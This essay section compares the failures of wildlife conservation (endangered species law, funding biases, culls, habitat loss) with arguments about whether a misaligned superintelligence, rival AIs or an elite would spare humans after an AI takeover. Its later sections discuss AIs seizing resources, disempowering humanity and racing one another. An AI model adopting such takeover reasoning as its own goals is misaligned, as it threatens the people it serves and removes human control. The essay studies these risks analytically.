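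Emergency exceptions would be particularly dangerous if AIs were racing each other, because each could defend taking farmland or electricity from humans with Hegseth's argument for the exemption, that it couldn't wait to see whether a threat came true. The fear could be sincere, and even correct. Rules for AI could require evidence that no alternative exists, as the committee's ordinary process does, and give the decision to someone who gains nothing from the exemption. But the committee's example shows that these safeguards achieve little if a single official can bypass the tests.

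The protected animals had no part in these decisions. People sued on behalf of the fish at Tellico and the whales in the Gulf, and other people overruled them. The families at Tellico couldn't keep their farms either, but they could contest the price in court and vote against the politicians who had wanted the dam. A stronger rule for humans would let anyone who would lose their home refuse the exemption.

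## What does protection for beauty or mere existence leave out?

Cost explains many failures of conservation law, but some would remain even if protection were free. People protect wildlife for reasons of their own, and those reasons don't extend to every animal. Similar gaps could leave humans unprotected if their safety depended on a superintelligence or an elite liking them.

### The reasons in the laws

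At the start of the Endangered Species Act, Congress justifies saving species by their "esthetic, ecological, educational, historical, recreational, and scientific value" to the nation and its people (U.S. Code, *Congressional findings and declaration of purposes and policy*, 2015). The list doesn't include an owl's own interest in staying alive.

The Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty that nearly every country has joined, goes further. Its preamble lists the "intrinsic value of biological diversity" before nine other kinds of value, including economic and aesthetic value. Something has intrinsic value if it is worth having for its own sake. But the treaty attributes this value to diversity, which is a property of living things as a collection. A country could lose nine-tenths of its blackbirds and still have as many species as before. *Evolving conservation*, a paper on unconventional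 ways to restore animal populations, points out that the United States never ratified the treaty and doesn't follow its targets.

### Whose loss counts in court

To sue in an American federal court, people need standing, which roughly means that what they are suing over must injure them personally. In the 1960s Disney planned a ski resort at Mineral King, a valley in California's Sierra Nevada, and the Sierra Club sued to stop it. The Supreme Court accepted in *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972) that spoiling a landscape can injure the people who enjoy it. But the club lost, four to three, because it had claimed a general interest in conservation and hadn't said that any of its members used the valley. The club went back to the lower court with members who did, and Disney never built the resort.

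In his dissent, Justice William O. Douglas argued that the valley itself should be able to sue, with people who knew it well speaking for it. He pointed out that the law already allowed ships and companies to be parties to lawsuits.

*Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) concerned American funding for projects abroad. One member of Defenders had been to Egypt and hoped to return to see Nile crocodiles. Another had been to Sri Lanka and hoped to return to see elephants and leopards. Justice Scalia wrote that wanting to look at an animal, even purely for its beauty, is an interest that courts can protect. But the Court held that neither woman had standing because neither had definite plans to go back. Justice Anthony Kennedy conceded that it might seem trivial to make them buy plane tickets before they could sue.

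These rules recognise aesthetic value but give existence value almost no weight. Someone in Ohio who would be miserable if the last Nile crocodile died, but has no wish to see one, can't sue on that ground, and neither can the crocodile. In 1988 an appeals court wrote that the palila, a Hawaiian bird whose trees the state's sheep were eating, had come to court as a plaintiff in its own right. The same court dismissed this as a passing remark in 2004, when it ruled on a case that a lawyer had brought against the navy's use of sonar in the name of the world's whales and dolphins. It held that Congress could let animals sue but hadn't done so in the Endangered Species Act.

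### Putting a price on existence

The economist John Krutilla explained in 1967 why people might pay for something they never intend to use. Some people, he wrote, like knowing that North America still has wilderness, even though they would be appalled to find themselves in it. Krutilla also thought such places would become more valuable over time, because factories keep getting better at making goods but nobody can make another Grand Canyon. Destroying it would be permanent. Market prices leave out the value people place on the canyon's existence because nobody can charge them for being glad it exists.

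Economists therefore ask people directly. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Richard Carson and colleagues described to Americans a plan to prevent another such spill. They asked each person whether they would vote for it if it raised their taxes by a given amount, which varied from person to person. Most of these people would never visit that coast, but the median household was willing to pay about $31, or about $2.8 billion for the whole country.

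The main objection is that the sums people offer barely rise with the number of animals saved. William Desvousges and colleagues, whose work Exxon funded, asked people what they would pay to cover ponds of waste oil in which migrating birds were drowning. One group read that this would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and another 200,000. The groups' average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so the amount per bird fell from four cents in the first group to about a twentieth of a cent in the last.

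Daniel Kahneman and other psychologists suggest that people picture one bird soaked in oil and pay according to how bad it makes them feel. Carson replies that most surveys find that people pay more to save more, and that this one was poorly designed. Respondents read that even 200,000 birds were only about 2% of the population, so all three losses may have sounded small. That criticism is fair, and it also suggests a more sensible reading of the answers. Someone who only wants the species to survive has no reason to pay more for 200,000 birds if none of the losses would endanger it, but that person gives little weight to the birds that drown.

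### Eagles, eels and giant earwigs

People don't value the existence of all species equally. In *Patterns of Behavior in Endangered Species Preservation*, Metrick and Weitzman (1996) studied how the US government decided which species to protect and how much to spend on each. What they called visceral traits, such as a species' size and whether people think of it as a higher form of life, mattered much more to these decisions than scientific traits, such as how endangered it was and how few close relatives it had.

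*Patterns of behavior in biodiversity preservation* (1994), an earlier version of their study, lists the bald eagle, the Florida scrub jay and the grizzly bear as species that got a lot of attention despite being in relatively little danger. Eels, wild toads and all plants got very little. The public seems to share these priorities. When Donald Coursey of the University of Chicago asked Americans how important it was to save each of 247 listed land animals, eagles, whooping cranes and grizzlies ranked at the top, and rats, bats and beetles near the bottom. High Country News reported that federal spending followed the same pattern, with nearly $5 million for each Florida panther and little or nothing for the Tooth Cave spider. *Biocultural aspects of species extinctions* cites a more recent finding by Bellon that a species' popularity on the internet affected its federal funding more than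 its official priority rank did.

The bias extends beyond the United States. Benoit Guénard, Alice Hughes and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong collected records of nearly 15,000 conservation projects that governments and charities funded between 1992 and 2017. The projects received $1.93 billion, or about $77 million a year, according to the university's *Who Gets the Lion's Share?* (2025). Almost 94% of threatened species got nothing, while nearly a third of the money went to species that weren't threatened. Seven species of sea turtle received 87% of the funding for reptiles, although more than a thousand lizards and snakes are threatened. Insects and plants each got about 6% of all the money.

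Neglect also makes it harder to find out which animals need help. In an article on HKU's website, Hughes says she has lost count of the colleagues who switched to studying other animals because their research was hard to fund. Freshwater snails have some of the highest rates of recent extinction and some of the most outdated assessments.

Popular animals can protect unpopular ones that live in the same place. Binbin Li and Stuart Pimm found that the giant panda's range overlaps with those of 70% of the forest mammals that live only in mainland China. Money spent on saving pandas therefore also helps protect other animals, including some shrews. But reserves designed for one animal may not suit another. Since the 1960s, leopards have disappeared from about four-fifths of the panda reserves where they used to live, and wolves from about three-quarters. Pandas need much less space than these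 predators, and they eat bamboo, so they don't lose food when people poach deer.

### Kinds and individuals

In the early 2000s the British government began shooting ruddy ducks, an American species that had escaped from collections and settled in Britain. Some had flown to Spain and bred with the endangered white-headed duck. Conservationists feared that the white-headed duck would disappear as a separate species, even though the hybrids were healthy and the Spanish ducks that mated with ruddy ducks presumably didn't mind. Marksmen reduced Britain's ruddy duck population from about 6,000 to a few dozen.

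Similarly, in 2024 the Fish and Wildlife Service approved a plan under which people may shoot up to about 450,000 barred owls over 30 years to protect the northern spotted owl, which competes with them. Barred owls are common enough for the species to survive the loss. The philosopher Tom Regan called it "environmental fascism" to hold that individuals may be sacrificed for the good of the whole. Defenders of such culls are probably right that spotted owls may soon die out without the culls, but a barred owl has as much to lose by being shot as a spotted owl has by being driven out of its forest.

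Permits for incidental take work on the same principle. Wind farms in Hawaii may kill a set number of protected bats if they pay for measures such as restoring forest for other bats. If those measures produce more bats than the turbines kill, the species gains, but the bats that hit the turbines don't benefit. The law similarly forbids leaving land out of critical habitat if the species would go extinct as a result, but not if only the animals living there would die.

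Biologists have tried to work out how few animals are enough. In 1981 Mark Shaffer proposed defining a minimum viable population as the smallest one with a 99% chance of surviving for 1,000 years. One danger is the loss of genetic variety, because in a small population some gene variants disappear by chance in every generation. The share of the original variety that remains is roughly

V = (1 − 1/(2N))^t

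where N is the number of animals that breed, assuming they all have an equal chance of leaving young, and t is the number of generations. Over 40 generations, which for humans would be about 1,000 years, a population of 50 breeders keeps 67% of its variety, one of 500 keeps 96% and one of 4,000 keeps 99.5%. Fires, epidemics and bad luck raise the number needed. Lochran Traill and colleagues reviewed estimates for 212 species in 2007 and found a median of 4,169.

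That figure helps someone decide how large a reserve to buy, but it also makes every animal above the minimum seem expendable.

### Zoos, freezers and the dire wolf

If people only want a species to exist, the species may not need a habitat. In 1987, when only 27 California condors were alive, biologists caught the last wild one and bred the birds in zoos. Several hundred now exist, many of them in the wild, and without the zoos the species would probably have died out. San Diego Zoo keeps frozen cells from more than 10,000 animals. In 2020 scientists used some of them to clone a black-footed ferret that had died in the 1980s. *Evolving conservation* recommends collecting such material from wild animals whenever the chance arises. The aim is to help wild populations, but having frozen cells can also make losing those populations seem less serious.

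Interior Secretary Doug Burgum took this idea further in April 2025, after the company Colossal Biosciences announced that it had brought back the dire wolf, which died out more than 10,000 years ago. Most experts think the pups are grey wolves with some edited genes, according to Inside Climate News. But Burgum told his staff that anyone in anguish about losing a species could now bring it back: "Pick your favorite species and call up Colossal" (Chaney 2025). He also compared the endangered species list to the Hotel California, because species enter and never leave, and blamed a focus on "regulation more than innovation" (Futurism's *Conservation Consternation*). Later that month, his department proposed removing the definition of harm that covered damage to habitat.

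Chris Servheen, who used to run the government's recovery programme for grizzly bears, replied that you can't put animals in a zoo and call them recovered, because they need wild habitat. Krutilla's argument depended on extinction being permanent. If Burgum were right that it can be reversed, people who cared only about existence could let a species die out now and have it brought back later.

Many people would still object to a copy. In 1982, the philosopher Robert Elliot compared restored nature to a forged painting, arguing that people value a wild place partly for its history, which nobody can reproduce. By that standard, a wolf with edited genes is a fake. But even a perfect copy wouldn't help the animals that lost their homes. Men from Iceland killed the last known pair of great auks in 1844 for a collector who presumably admired the species but was satisfied with a stuffed specimen.

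### Musk's curious AI

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI in 2023, hopes an AI would spare humans because it found them interesting. He said that year that the safest AI would probably be maximally curious and truthful, because to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023).

Musk gave a fuller version in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that an AI that wants to understand the universe has to be curious, and that a curious AI would want to see where humanity goes next. He said Earth is more interesting than Mars, which has a lot of rocks. If the AI killed everyone, he argued, it would gain material for only slightly more robots, nearly identical to those it already had, and would lose everything it could have learned from watching people. He added that none of this is certain.

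Patel objected that humans are also trying to understand the universe but aren't helping chimpanzees spread. Musk answered that people have set up protected zones for chimpanzees and chosen not to exterminate them. In an interview broadcast that October, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), a Chinese news report, he said a superintelligence might have little interest in controlling people, much as people don't usually interfere with chimpanzees in the forest.

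People find chimpanzees fascinating but still clear their forests to grow crops and dig mines. Few of those people want to control chimpanzees or exterminate the species. Hjalmar Kühl and colleagues estimated that the number of western chimpanzees fell by about 80% between 1990 and 2014, and most of the survivors live outside national parks.

Patel also asked why an AI would find humans the most interesting thing it could make out of the same atoms. Yudkowsky and Soares develop this point in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, a page on their book's website. They think an AI that enjoyed studying minds could design more fascinating ones than ours. An AI also might not enjoy studying anything. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, they argue that it could investigate the world without enjoying it, by calculating how useful a piece of information is likely to be and looking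 for it only when the search is worth the effort.

*Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy* gives a similar answer to people who hope that an AI would preserve humans as conservationists preserve nature. It calls the human wish to preserve nature a "weird contingent drive" that an AI probably wouldn't share. Even if an AI did share it, its other preferences would affect what it preserved, as ours do. People campaign for pandas and ignore the giant earwig. Many would happily wipe out malaria mosquitoes, or alter the screwworm fly so that its larvae stopped eating living animals. An AI might likewise keep humans but breed out their music or loneliness if it found those distasteful.

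The claim that a liking for preservation would be an unlikely accident seems too strong for AIs that learn from human writing. That writing contains a lot of praise for wild places and endangered animals, so these AIs are more likely than an alien to pick up the liking, though they could also pick up its biases.

Curiosity is also an unreliable protection. Scott Alexander writes in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but this is rarely good for the flies. A curious AI might make half of humanity suffer as a control group for the other half. It might dissect a few thousand people, learn the basic principles and then run simulations. Or it might learn all it wanted to know about happy people and move on to something else, which would leave people in the same position as the blackbird.

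### How many people an admirer would need

Musk's argument is most convincing when the worry is total extinction. An AI that found humans even slightly interesting would have a reason to keep some of them. How many it kept, and how they lived, would depend on what it found interesting about them.

| What the AI values | The least that might satisfy it |
|---|---|
| Information about humans | Scans, books and recordings, with nobody left alive |
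| The survival of the species | About 4,000 people in a reserve |
| Seeing what people do next | One free society, perhaps the size of Iceland's, with about 400,000 people |
| The variety of human cultures | A thousand speakers of each of the world's 7,000 or so languages, or 7 million people |
| Each person's own life | All eight billion people |

The numbers are rough, and the second uses a median for other species, but every row except the last leaves out more than 99.9% of the people alive today. Four thousand people is about one in two million, too few to include a speaker of every language unless many of them spoke two.

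If an AI wanted to keep anything of humanity, Yudkowsky and Soares think it would more likely keep a record of people than a reserve for them to live in. They imagine it storing people's brains, or a file of how their atoms were arranged, and perhaps selling a copy to aliens who would run the people in a digital zoo.

An admirer might still prefer more people to fewer, but the survey about the oily ponds suggests how weak that preference could be. A hundred times as many birds raised the average offer by 10%. If the amount people would pay grows as a power of the number saved, the exponent is log(1.1)/log(100), or about 0.02. Eight billion is a million times eight thousand, and a million to the power of 0.02 is about 1.3, so on that curve eight billion people would be worth only about a third more than eight thousand. An AI could easily count people, so it needn't share this human habit,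 but the count wouldn't change its mind if it valued the species and not its members.

The bias towards protecting attractive animals could extend to humans. An AI that loved mathematics might keep mathematicians, or people it thought would have gifted children. An elite would probably keep people who amused it or reminded it of itself. Everyone else might get as little protection as the eels did.

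### From admiration to rights

Admiration for a species can grow into something better, which is concern for the individual animal. In 1970 the biologist Roger Payne released an album of humpback whale songs, which became a bestseller and helped to turn public opinion against whaling. At first campaigners mostly wanted to save whales from extinction. Today many people object when Norwegian or Icelandic whalers kill a minke whale, although minkes are common and the hunts don't threaten the species. This change took a few decades, among people who no longer needed whale oil.

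Some countries have tried to protect nature for its own sake. Ecuador's 2008 constitution gives nature a right to exist and to regenerate, and lets anyone go to court to defend it. In 2021 the country's Constitutional Court relied on these rights to stop mining in the Los Cedros cloud forest. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, with two guardians to speak for it, which is close to what Justice Douglas had wanted for Mineral King. But existing rights to use the water survived, and a hydroelectric scheme still diverts some of the river's headwaters.

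Giving a river rights doesn't necessarily help any particular fish. In 2022, Ecuador's court held that individual wild animals have rights too, in a case about Estrellita, a woolly monkey who had lived in a librarian's home for 18 years. Officials had seized her and put her in a zoo, where she died within weeks. The court found that the librarian had violated Estrellita's rights by keeping her, and that the officials had violated them by moving her without considering her needs.

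Several philosophers have proposed rights that would cover the blackbirds' wood. John Hadley argues that wild animals should own the territory they need to live, with human guardians managing it for them. A contractor would then have to negotiate with the blackbirds' guardian before felling any trees. In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka compare communities of wild animals to sovereign nations, whose land others may not invade or colonise. Animals that live among people, as many blackbirds do, would be more like foreign residents, with a right to stay but not all the rights of citizens. Steve Cooke thinks neither property nor sovereignty is necessary, and bases a right to habitat directly on an animal's interest in living where it does.

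All three theories protect common and ugly animals as well as rare and beautiful ones, and a frozen cell isn't a substitute under any of them. They also have awkward consequences. A guardian who speaks for both the hawks and the blackbirds in a wood has to decide what to do when their interests conflict. Barred owls now live in the spotted owls' forests, and it isn't clear which species' territory they are.

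Such rights would be simpler for people, who can say where they live and speak for themselves. Human rights law already protects people whether or not anyone admires them. This wouldn't give an indifferent AI a reason to respect anyone's rights, but it does affect what its makers should try to teach it. An AI that had learned to admire humanity could be satisfied with keeping a few thousand fine examples. If it had learned instead that people have a right to the places they live in, someone it found dull would have as strong a claim to her home as anyone else.

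## Would slight concern be enough, if sparing humans costs little?

Probably the strongest objection to the habitat precedent is that an AI might spare humans without admiring them much or respecting their rights, if doing so took almost none of its resources. People fail to save wildlife because saving it takes land, timber and money that they want for other things. A superintelligence that could reach other planets and stars would give up a far smaller share of its resources to spare humans, so it might do so even if it cared about them much less than people care about blackbirds.

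### One part in a billion

Paul Christiano made this objection in a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* He guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Sparing them would mainly delay the AI, since building industry as fast as possible would wreck the climate. He thought keeping the Earth livable would slow it down by about a month. Burning the biosphere for energy would gain it even less, and a very powerful AI could make itself safe from humans using less than a trillionth of its resources.

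Christiano argued that if sparing humans took so small a share of an AI's resources, almost any concern for them would outweigh the gain from killing them. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on preserving the environment, and even on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects an AI's preferences to be just as messy, and doesn't see how anyone could be confident that none of them would favour the civilisation that built it. But an AI could also have a slight preference for humans to die. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, mainly because AIs might fight each other or want something incompatible with human life.

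A rough calculation supports his range. The universe is expanding ever faster, so every year some galaxies move permanently out of reach. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates this loss at about one part in five billion a year. An AI that delayed by a month would therefore lose about one part in 60 billion of everything it could ever use.

Soares replied that his post was only about AIs that don't care about humans at all. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something like humans, but he expected such an AI to build an improved imitation of them, which he would still count as killing everyone.

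Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, applied the objection to animals in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025). He argues that the species now in danger are hard to save, because people don't notice the harm, can't agree to stop it or would have to put up with damage from the animals. A mature superintelligence would have no reason to farm humans and could look after them with few resources, so Nesov expects neither extinction nor misery if it cares about them slightly. He compares this to how people would probably treat a civilisation of intelligent octopuses if letting it live took few resources and was completely safe. He still expects humans to be permanently without power and to have only a tiny fraction of the resources that AIs control.

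The locations of the world's nature reserves fit Nesov's account of people. Lucas Joppa and Alexander Pfaff found in 2009 that most countries put their reserves disproportionately on high, steep land far from roads and cities, where protection costs the least.

### A hole in the sphere

The cost of sparing humans is easiest to calculate for sunlight. Suppose an AI encloses the Sun in solar collectors but leaves a hole so that light still reaches the Earth. Sunlight spreads over a sphere whose radius is the Earth's distance from the Sun, d. The Earth blocks a disc with its own radius, R. The share of sunlight it receives is

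πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)²

With R at 6,400 km and d at 150 million km, this is about 4.5 × 10^-10, or a little under half a billionth.

People could survive on much less. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 billion watts.

| What the AI leaves for people | Power in trillions of watts | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| Energy for eight billion human bodies | 0.8 | 2 × 10^-15 |
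| Shelters using 10 kilowatts a person, roughly what Americans use now | 80 | 2 × 10^-13 |
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 174,000 | 4.5 × 10^-10 |

An AI that cared only slightly about humans might choose the shelters, which need about 1/2,000 of the power the Earth receives from the Sun. People would live, but everything outdoors, including the blackbirds, would freeze.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky argues that the size of the solar system doesn't make humans safe. He compares the Sun's output to the roughly $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire. On that scale, the sunlight that reaches Earth is worth $77. Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford it. If he spent $77 on a cookie, it would be mainly because he wanted the cookie. Likewise, an AI that didn't care about humans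 would have no reason to leave a gap in its solar collectors for sunlight to reach Earth, since it would lose a little energy and gain nothing.

He also explained why he expects some AI to want all the sunlight. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. Companies want AIs that keep working on hard problems, and an AI that can always use a little more energy will not let any go to waste.

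Yudkowsky's reply answers people who rely only on the size of the solar system, but not Christiano, whose argument starts from an AI that cares a little. Several readers of Yudkowsky's essay said so. One estimated that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, which is more than a million times $77. Another thought a fairer comparison would be asking Arnault to let you keep $77 you already had. Yudkowsky's defenders answered that Arnault picks his own causes, and that nothing makes humans a likely choice for an AI. That seems too pessimistic, because humans would at least be among the things an AI knew best.

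### What counts as a little

Even an AI with some concern for people might not care enough to wait a month. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg estimated in 2013 that about four billion galaxies are within reach. If each has 100 billion stars, and a month's delay puts one in 60 billion of those stars out of reach, the AI would lose nearly seven billion stars by waiting, a little under one for each person alive.

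An AI that valued a human life as much as two stars would wait, but one that valued it at a thousandth of a star would not, even though it would care a little and might go to some trouble to save people if it had only one solar system. Waiting would lose only a tiny share of all the stars, but if the AI measures the loss by the number of stars, it can still outweigh a slight concern for humans.

Christiano's conclusion is much more likely to hold if the AI values each extra star less than the last, as people do with money, or if it sets aside part of its resources for each of the many things it wants. Humans mostly behave in one of these ways, but nobody knows whether a superintelligence would.

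Christiano also suggests that humans who kept control of their own AIs elsewhere in a very large universe might reward an AI for sparing people. Those humans could run simulations of AIs that wrongly believe they have taken over, and reward the ones that are kind. A real AI that had just taken over couldn't be sure it wasn't in such a simulation. A related idea, evidential cooperation in large worlds, is that an agent should treat well what others value, because its own choice is evidence of what similar agents far away will choose. Soares says this idea has looked like mumbo-jumbo whenever he has examined it closely. Even a small chance that these arguments are right would be enough if sparing humans took only a billionth of the AI's resources, but the AI would have to find them persuasive before it had done the damage.

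### The wrong kind of concern

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could care about people and still ruin their lives. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they imagine an AI that devotes a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish, and so destroy humanity the first time someone wished for that. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it might count nearly all animals as people, give them equal weight, and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal.

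Christiano had answered an earlier version of this argument in another exchange with Soares in 2023. He wrote that when ordinary people try to help a creature and find that it hates the help, they try something else, and he saw no reason to think this takes a rare and precise form of caring. Humans are the only example so far of minds this capable, and by his estimate they would spend more than a millionth of their resources on helping weaker beings get what they want. He thought it odd to be confident that AIs would be a million times less kind, especially since their makers train them on human writing and reward them for treating people well. Soares still doubted that an AI would end up with this kind of concern, but he moved somewhat towards thinking it might keep people and change them to its taste instead of killing them.

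Christiano's answer is more convincing if the AI only has to leave people alone. An AI that kept its factories off the Earth wouldn't need to work out what people want. But if it put eight billion people in shelters, it would have to decide how large the rooms were, who lived with whom and whether anyone could have children. The fewer resources it gave up to spare people, the more of these decisions it would have to make, and the more people's lives would depend on exactly what it cared about.

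In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates how likely slight concern is to save people. He thinks keeping people alive would probably delay an AI by less than a month and use well under a billionth of its resources. He gives an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to do so, and about a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. Together, these estimates imply a roughly 70% chance that people survive the growth of AI industry because of slight concern. After adding deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that want people dead, he expects about half of all people to die if misaligned AIs take over, with a 25% chance of extinction.

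One reader accepted most of Greenblatt's reasoning but put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. Both this figure and Greenblatt's are guesses, as he says of his own, but they suggest that the disagreement is mostly about whether AIs would care at all, and much less about how much they would have to give up to spare humans.

### What people pay to save nature

Humans are a test of how a powerful species treats weaker ones when sparing them costs fairly little. The UN Environment Programme's *State of Finance for Nature 2026* (2026) reports that the world spent about $220 billion in 2023 on nature-based solutions, such as protecting forests and restoring wetlands. Only $23 billion of that was private money. In the same year, $7.3 trillion went into activities that damage nature. Of this, $2.4 trillion was public subsidies for things like fossil fuels, farming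 and water use, and the rest was private investment (ELD Initiative's *State of Finance for Nature 2026* (2026)).

The comparison is a little unfair, because the larger figure includes all the investment in power stations and factories, most of which people need. The subsidies are a better comparison, since governments choose to pay them. They came to about 2% of world output, while spending on nature was about 0.2%.

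UNEP wants that spending to rise to $571 billion a year by 2030, or 0.5% of world output, so that nature can recover (Scimex's *For every dollar we spend protecting nature, we spend $30 destroying it* (2026)). Humans now spend roughly 40% of that amount. If sparing humans took a billionth of a superintelligence's resources, that share would be five million times smaller than the 0.5% UNEP wants. Even if only a hundredth of present spending is for nature's own sake, and the rest is for purposes such as flood protection and tourism, people already give up 20,000 times the share that Christiano's argument requires.

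These figures support the objection, but less strongly because people don't reliably save animals even when it is cheap. The Christmas Island pipistrelle was a bat that lived only on one Australian island. Biologists had watched it decline for years and urged the government to breed it in captivity, which would have cost Australia next to nothing. The government approved a rescue in July 2009. When the team arrived in August, they found only one bat and failed to catch it, and nobody has detected the species since that month. Greenblatt allows that AIs might fail in a similar way, since even very capable agents may never get round to a tiny priority that is unlike anything else they are doing.

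### Whether wealth helps

If people neglect nature because protecting it is expensive, they should protect more of it as they get richer. Economists call one version of this idea the environmental Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who had suggested that inequality first rises and then falls as a country develops. A simple form is

D = a + bY − cY²

where D is the damage, Y is income per person, and a, b and c are positive numbers that researchers estimate from data. Damage rises with income until Y reaches b/(2c) and then falls. Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger found curves like this in 1995 for many kinds of air and water pollution. Most peaked before income reached $8,000 per person in 1985 dollars.

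The evidence for wildlife is weaker. In 2005, Michael McPherson and Michael Nieswiadomy found a similar curve for the share of a country's birds and mammals that are threatened. But in 2003, Simon Dietz and Neil Adger had found no such curve for species loss in tropical countries, although richer governments did put more effort into conservation. Extinction can't follow the curve the way smoke does, because lost species don't return when a country gets rich.

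Rich countries also move some of the damage abroad. In 2025, Alex Wiebe and David Wilcove traced the forests that other countries had cleared to supply 24 developed countries between 2001 and 2015. On average, the 24 destroyed 15 times as much habitat for forest animals abroad as at home. Vietnam also moved some of its logging abroad. Patrick Meyfroidt and Eric Lambin calculated that the wood it took from other countries' forests between 1987 and 2006, much of it illegally cut, was equivalent to about 39% of the regrowth of its own forests.

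Wealth seems to do most to curb environmental damage when the people causing the damage also suffer from it. Voters breathe their own city's air, but seldom see the forests cleared for their beef and timber. An AI that didn't need air or a mild climate would likewise suffer little from the damage it caused, even if its factories were next door to people's homes.

Wealth also increases what people want. The total weight of wild mammals has fallen by more than half since the 1850s, while humans have become many times richer. This is evidence against the idea that rich agents are kind. It is weaker evidence against Christiano's argument, because humans still get nearly everything they use from the planet they share with wildlife, and an AI with industry throughout the solar system would not depend on Earth in this way.

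### Why people don't pay small costs

Some of the neglect is indifference, or at least inattention. One night in October 2023, nearly 1,000 migrating birds died after flying into the windows of a convention centre in Chicago. Volunteers had been collecting dead birds there for decades. The next summer the owners covered the glass with a dotted film for $1.2 million, and deaths fell by about 95%. The film had been affordable all along, but nobody with the power to buy it had cared enough until the disaster made the news.

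Poor coordination explains more of the sea ice loss. Each country pays the full cost of cutting its emissions but gets only a small part of the benefit, so even people who care about seals have a reason to let others go first. Competition drives much land clearing. A Queensland rancher who leaves the gliders' forest standing earns less than neighbours who clear theirs, and he may eventually have to sell to one of them.

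Most people say they want to save wildlife and many give money to help, so indifference alone is a poor explanation for habitat destruction. But their concern is weak. Governments can find large sums for things that frighten them, such as the roughly 2.5% of world output they spend on their armed forces. The biggest losses seem to happen where concern is weak and whoever acts first bears the cost.

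| Reason for not paying | A single superintelligence | Many rival AIs | An elite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | The main danger | Dangerous if most of them don't care | Less likely, since its members are human |
| Poor coordination | Doesn't apply | Applies unless they can make agreements that hold | Applies, since each member can leave it to the others |
| Competition | Doesn't apply once it has no rivals | Probably the main danger | Applies if it has rivals at home or abroad |

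A single AI with no rivals could wait a month and lose one part in 60 billion. In a race, the same delay could be a serious disadvantage. If industry doubles every year, a rival that didn't wait will be 6% larger after that month. If industry doubles every month, the rival will be twice as large. If all the AIs waited, they would together lose almost nothing, but any one of them that waited alone could lose a war as a result.

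Rival AIs might be better than governments at making such agreements, for instance if they could inspect each other's code. But they could also agree to divide up the Earth and leave humans out of the negotiations. If only one of them cared about people, it could still build the shelters by itself, because they take few resources, but it couldn't keep the climate livable without stopping the others' factories.

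An elite has the best reason to care about ordinary people, and perhaps the most to give up by helping them. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* that ordinary people would be fine even if a few oligarchs captured the gains from AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, and Alexander jokes that the worst outcome would be owning a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. The arithmetic is reasonable, since giving everyone $10,000 a year would take about 0.7% of a world economy that had grown a hundredfold.

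The UN asks rich countries to give that same share of national income in foreign aid. In 2024 they gave 0.33%. An elite as generous as today's rich countries would therefore pay everyone nearly $5,000 a year, far more than the world's poorest people have now. But the money would help only if people could buy what they needed. On the island with one landlord, keeping the workers as well off as before takes about a sixth of the harvest, whether there are 300 machines or 2,400, because the machines drive up the price of land as fast as they add to the grain. Growth reduces the share of output needed to spare people only if it comes from resources they don't need, such as asteroids.

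### Staying alive without being in charge

Christiano's billionth is the share of resources an AI would give up to let people live. Leaving them in control would mean giving up vastly more. Even an equal split between humans and AIs would take half of everything from the AIs, which is 500 million times as much. Nesov therefore expects humans to survive but lose power, since slight concern could be enough for an AI to spare them but nowhere near enough for it to leave them in control.

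People disagree about how bad that would be. *Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* (2025) argues that nearly everyone is already subject to decisions they can't affect, so a world run by AIs might feel much the same to most people. That is true of a single voter, but voters, workers and soldiers have leverage together. An elite could pay everyone a good income and abolish elections, and people would then have no way to object if the payments stopped. Yudkowsky and Soares would consider it a tragedy even if humanity were happy but confined to a billionth of the universe, because of everything people could have done with the rest.

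Humans without power would also depend on continuing to need few resources. A population that grew by 1% a year would be about 21,000 times larger after 1,000 years, and an AI that set aside a fixed amount of resources for people would have to stop the growth somehow. South Africa's Kruger National Park protected its elephants from hunters, and fences kept most of them in. Between 1967 and 1994, the park's managers shot more than 14,000 elephants because they thought the park had room for only about 7,000.

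Nesov's hopeful outcome also requires AIs to keep their own values, and those of their successors, from drifting for as long as humans exist. If there were a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that the AIs stopped caring about humans, people would have about a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years (0.999^1000), and no way to improve those odds.
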